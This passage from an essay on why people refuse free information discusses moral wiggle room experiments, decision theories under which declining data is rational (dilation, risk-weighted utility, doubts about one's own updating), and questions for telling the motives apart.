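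The usual explanation is that these 18 people wanted an excuse. Someone who takes $6 while knowing that another person will get $1 has to think of herself as selfish, but someone who did not ask can tell herself that A may have been better for both. Finding out could damage her good opinion of herself. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the original findings with a double-blind experiment. Even the experimenters could not link choices to participants, so fear of the experimenters' disapproval cannot be the whole explanation.

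But people may also fail to click because they are lazy, confused or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, point out that the usual comparison cannot separate these reasons from deliberate avoidance. Some selfish people avoid the information to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway. Some generous people forget to click and are then pleased that they can take the larger sum without feeling selfish.

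To separate the reasons, Exley and Kessler added a condition in which the $6 or $5 went to a third person instead of the chooser. A chooser who wants to seem fair can then click and pick the fair option without losing money, so concern for her image gives her no reason to stay ignorant. Across four studies with 4,626 participants in total, many people still did not click. Exley and Kessler conclude that image concerns explain at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance in the original design. If 45 people in 100 stay ignorant when their own money is at stake, about 30 to 36 would do so when it is not.

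Most of their participants worked online for a tenth of the original payments, which may have encouraged them to hurry, but the results were similar when 222 students played for the original sums. The experiment is good evidence that many people who skip the button are not looking for an excuse.

Other results show that at least some people avoid information deliberately. Grossman and Hua mention studies in which people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which laziness cannot explain. They also report that people who would remain ignorant by default readily look when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish. But the share who stay ignorant falls sharply when people have to actively choose ignorance, and in one study it fell when the button to reveal the information and the final choice appeared on separate screens. Studies in Norway found no effect, and a recent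 study of whether eating meat makes people avoid information about its harms had mixed results. The tendency is real, but the figure from a single experiment is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

Like the present-biased smoker, a few people avoid information to restrain themselves. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which some participants chose not to learn how much they could gain by being selfish, so that they would not be tempted. This behavior was rare and often disappeared when the experimenters slightly changed the incentives or the wording.

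### Refusing information without any fear of it

Philosophers describe some agents who refuse free information even though they have no feelings about their beliefs and nobody reacts to what they know. These agents refuse it because of how they handle uncertainty.

An agent may not be able to settle on a single probability. Suppose she can pay 0.4 for a bet that returns 1 if a fair coin lands heads. She knows nothing about the bias of a second coin, so she considers every probability from 0 to 1 that it lands heads. Someone has tossed both coins and offers to tell her whether they match. If they do, the fair coin landed heads if and only if the second one did, so her probability of winning the bet changes from ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if they do not match. Philosophers call this dilation, and Grünwald and Halpern show that an agent can avoid it by ignoring the information.

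Dilation costs this agent money if she judges each act by its worst expected payoff. Before she hears the answer, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to her. After either answer, its worst expected payoff is −0.4, so she turns it down. By her own standards, hearing the answer loses her 0.1. An agent who gave the second coin a single probability of heads would never expect to lose by hearing the answer. If that probability was 0.9, she would bet only if the coins matched, and the answer would be worth 0.15 to her.

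An agent may also care about risk in a way that expected utility theory does not allow. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, an agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the improvement's probability instead of the probability itself. A cautious agent might square the probability.

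Suppose such an agent can bet 1 at even odds on a horse with an even chance of winning. She values the bet at −1 + 2 × 0.5² = −0.5 and declines it. She is then offered a free tip that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the tip is that the horse will win, she values the bet at −1 + 2 × 0.8² = 0.28 and takes it. But before she hears the tip, she has a 0.1 chance of losing 1, a 0.4 chance of winning 1, and a 0.5 chance of not betting. Her worst outcome is −1, and she has a 0.9 chance of doing at least 1 better and a 0.4 chance of doing 2 better, so she values hearing the tip at −1 + 0.9² + 0.4² = −0.03. This is less than the 0 she gets by not betting, so she refuses the tip, although an expected-utility maximiser would value it at 0.3.

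An expected-utility maximiser with precise probabilities can also refuse free information if she doubts that she will use it correctly. Neth gives the example of Ann, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. She can choose to see the first toss before deciding.

The tosses are independent, so seeing the first gives her no evidence about the second, and if she reasons correctly she will not bet. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. If she does, then after seeing heads she will be 90 per cent confident of tails, and the bet on tails will seem to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70, when it is actually worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −$0.50. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her. If she thinks she has a 10 per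 cent chance of committing the fallacy, she should pay up to 5 cents not to see it.

Neth's second example uses a coin of unknown bias, so the first toss helps predict the next. After seeing heads, Ann should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. She can make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. At 2/3, the small bet on heads is worth about $0.33 and the large one is worth −$2. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90 per cent sure of heads, the large bet will look better. If she overreacts with probability ε, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative once ε is above 1/7. When ε is below 1/7, the toss is still worth seeing, but less than it would be if she were certain not to overreact.

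Neth proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, gives an agent reason to refuse free information before some possible choice. Suppose the right probability after learning something is 0.6, but she might mistakenly have 0.7. A bet that breaks even at 0.65 will then look good to her only if she makes the mistake. The proof assumes that her mistakes are not linked to the truth. If she sometimes departed from the rules because of a reliable hunch, doing so could help her.

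In the examples, Ann may always update correctly and still be unsure that she will next time. Neth thinks it would be unreasonable for her to be certain, since her friends may all have committed the gambler's fallacy, and she may have a stroke or take a drug that impairs her reasoning. An agent that started out certain that it would always update correctly, and did update on its evidence, would remain certain whatever it learned about such risks. Neth notes that AI systems and other physical agents can malfunction too.

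This explains some ordinary habits without appealing to feelings. A teacher who marks essays without seeing the students' names avoids giving too much weight to their earlier grades. A patient may decline a blood test because a small change within the normal range would probably lead her or her doctor to seek unnecessary tests. An investor may look at her portfolio rarely because she expects to overreact to small movements, not because losses upset her. The investor's two possible motives can be hard to tell apart in practice, since both lead her to look rarely.

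### Does refusing free information count against a theory?

The main reply to these examples is that the theories that permit them are flawed. "Look before you leap" is common sense, so a theory that tells a careful agent to pay not to look is probably mistaken. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever allow an agent to pay not to see free data. If not, they say, the only acceptable theory they know of is Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved set of starting probabilities. Other writers have used the same argument against theories that allow aversion to ambiguity or risk. According to Neth, even Buchak considers it a serious drawback of her theory that information can have negative value.

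Neth answers that under expected utility theory, too, it can be rational to refuse free information if agents can doubt their own updating. Critics who object that the rival theories conflict with common sense on this point must therefore make the same objection to their own theory.

That answer works better for Ann than for the other two agents. Ann refuses the information because she fears making a mistake, and she would never have to refuse it if she were sure of her reasoning. The other two refuse it even though they expect to follow their theories perfectly. The cautious bettor's judgements also conflict. After a favourable tip, she accepts a 20 per cent chance of losing for an 80 per cent chance of winning, but before the tip she would rather not have a plan that gives her a 10 per cent chance of losing and a 40 per cent chance of winning.

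A defender of Buchak's theory could reply that caution applies to a whole plan and need not lead to the same judgement about each part. This may justify the bettor's first judgement, but then it is hard to see why she should abandon it after a favourable tip that she knew might come. Like the smoker, she stays ignorant to avoid later choosing something she does not want now, although her preferences would change because of what she learns, whereas the smoker's change as time passes.

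### Three questions that separate the cases

A person often has several reasons for avoiding a fact and may not know which matters most. Three questions can help separate the reasons. Would she still decline to learn the fact if nobody could find out that she knew it? Would a binding commitment remove her reluctance? Would she mind if someone used the fact on her behalf without telling her? The table gives the answers for some of the agents in the examples.

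| | Declines even in complete secrecy? | Reluctant even if she could bind her later choices? | Minds if someone uses the fact for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column player in Osborne's game | No | No | Yes, if the other player knows |
| Employer who threatens dismissal | No | No | Yes, if workers expect it |
| Passenger on the way to the play | Yes | Yes | No |
| Woman who dreads an untreatable disease | Yes | Yes | No |
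| Ann, who doubts her own updating | Yes | No | No, if the other person reasons well |

Secrecy matters to the column player and the employer because other people would change their behaviour if they knew, but it doesn't help the passenger, the woman or Ann. In the experiments on moral wiggle room, Larson and Capra's double-blind design came close to testing whether people avoid information when nobody can react to it, and participants still avoided it. But Grossman and Hua cite evidence that ignorance protects people from blame, so in ordinary life some participants may avoid information partly to escape blame from observers.

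In Britain, most buyers of life insurance do not have to disclose the result of a genetic test for Huntington's disease. People who know this and still decline the test probably have a reason other than insurance, such as dread.

Committing to a choice in advance would protect Ann from being harmed by information, but it would not protect people who have feelings about their beliefs. If Ann could bind herself not to bet on the second toss of the fair coin, seeing the first toss would do her no harm. Buchak's bettor could likewise safely hear the tip if she had already bound herself not to bet, and the agent with many probabilities could safely hear whether the coins matched if she had already made her bet. Binding herself to a retirement date would not help the woman who dreads the disease, because she would still have to live with knowing the result.

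The photographer who might frighten a bird is like the woman on both of these questions, since he would refuse to visit the nest even in secret, and no promise about where to put his camera would calm the bird. He differs from her because he objects only to the visit. If a neighbour already knew whether the bird would come, he would be glad to hear it, while the woman would not want to hear her result from anyone.

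We can tell whether an agent objects to knowing a fact or to what would follow from its use by asking whether she would let someone else use it for her. The woman would welcome a friend who knew her result and quietly improved her plans, so she objects to knowing it. *Psychological Persuasion* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) studies how a well-meaning adviser should inform someone whose beliefs affect their well-being. If that person dislikes information for its own sake but needs it to choose well, the adviser can just tell them what to do.

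This protects her only as long as the advice doesn't reveal the fact behind it. If her friend tells her to retire at 45, she will guess why. Some fertility clinics deal with this problem for people at risk of Huntington's disease. They test the embryos and use only unaffected ones, without telling the parents what the tests found. The parents can then protect their children without learning whether they have the mutation themselves.

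The question could also help show why people avoid the button in the experiments on moral wiggle room. Suppose a computer offered to choose option B for a participant whenever A would leave the other person with $1, and A otherwise, without telling her which case applied. A generous participant who skipped the button because it was a nuisance should accept the offer. One who wanted an excuse to take $6 would have to refuse, and would then find it harder to believe that she had merely not thought to ask.
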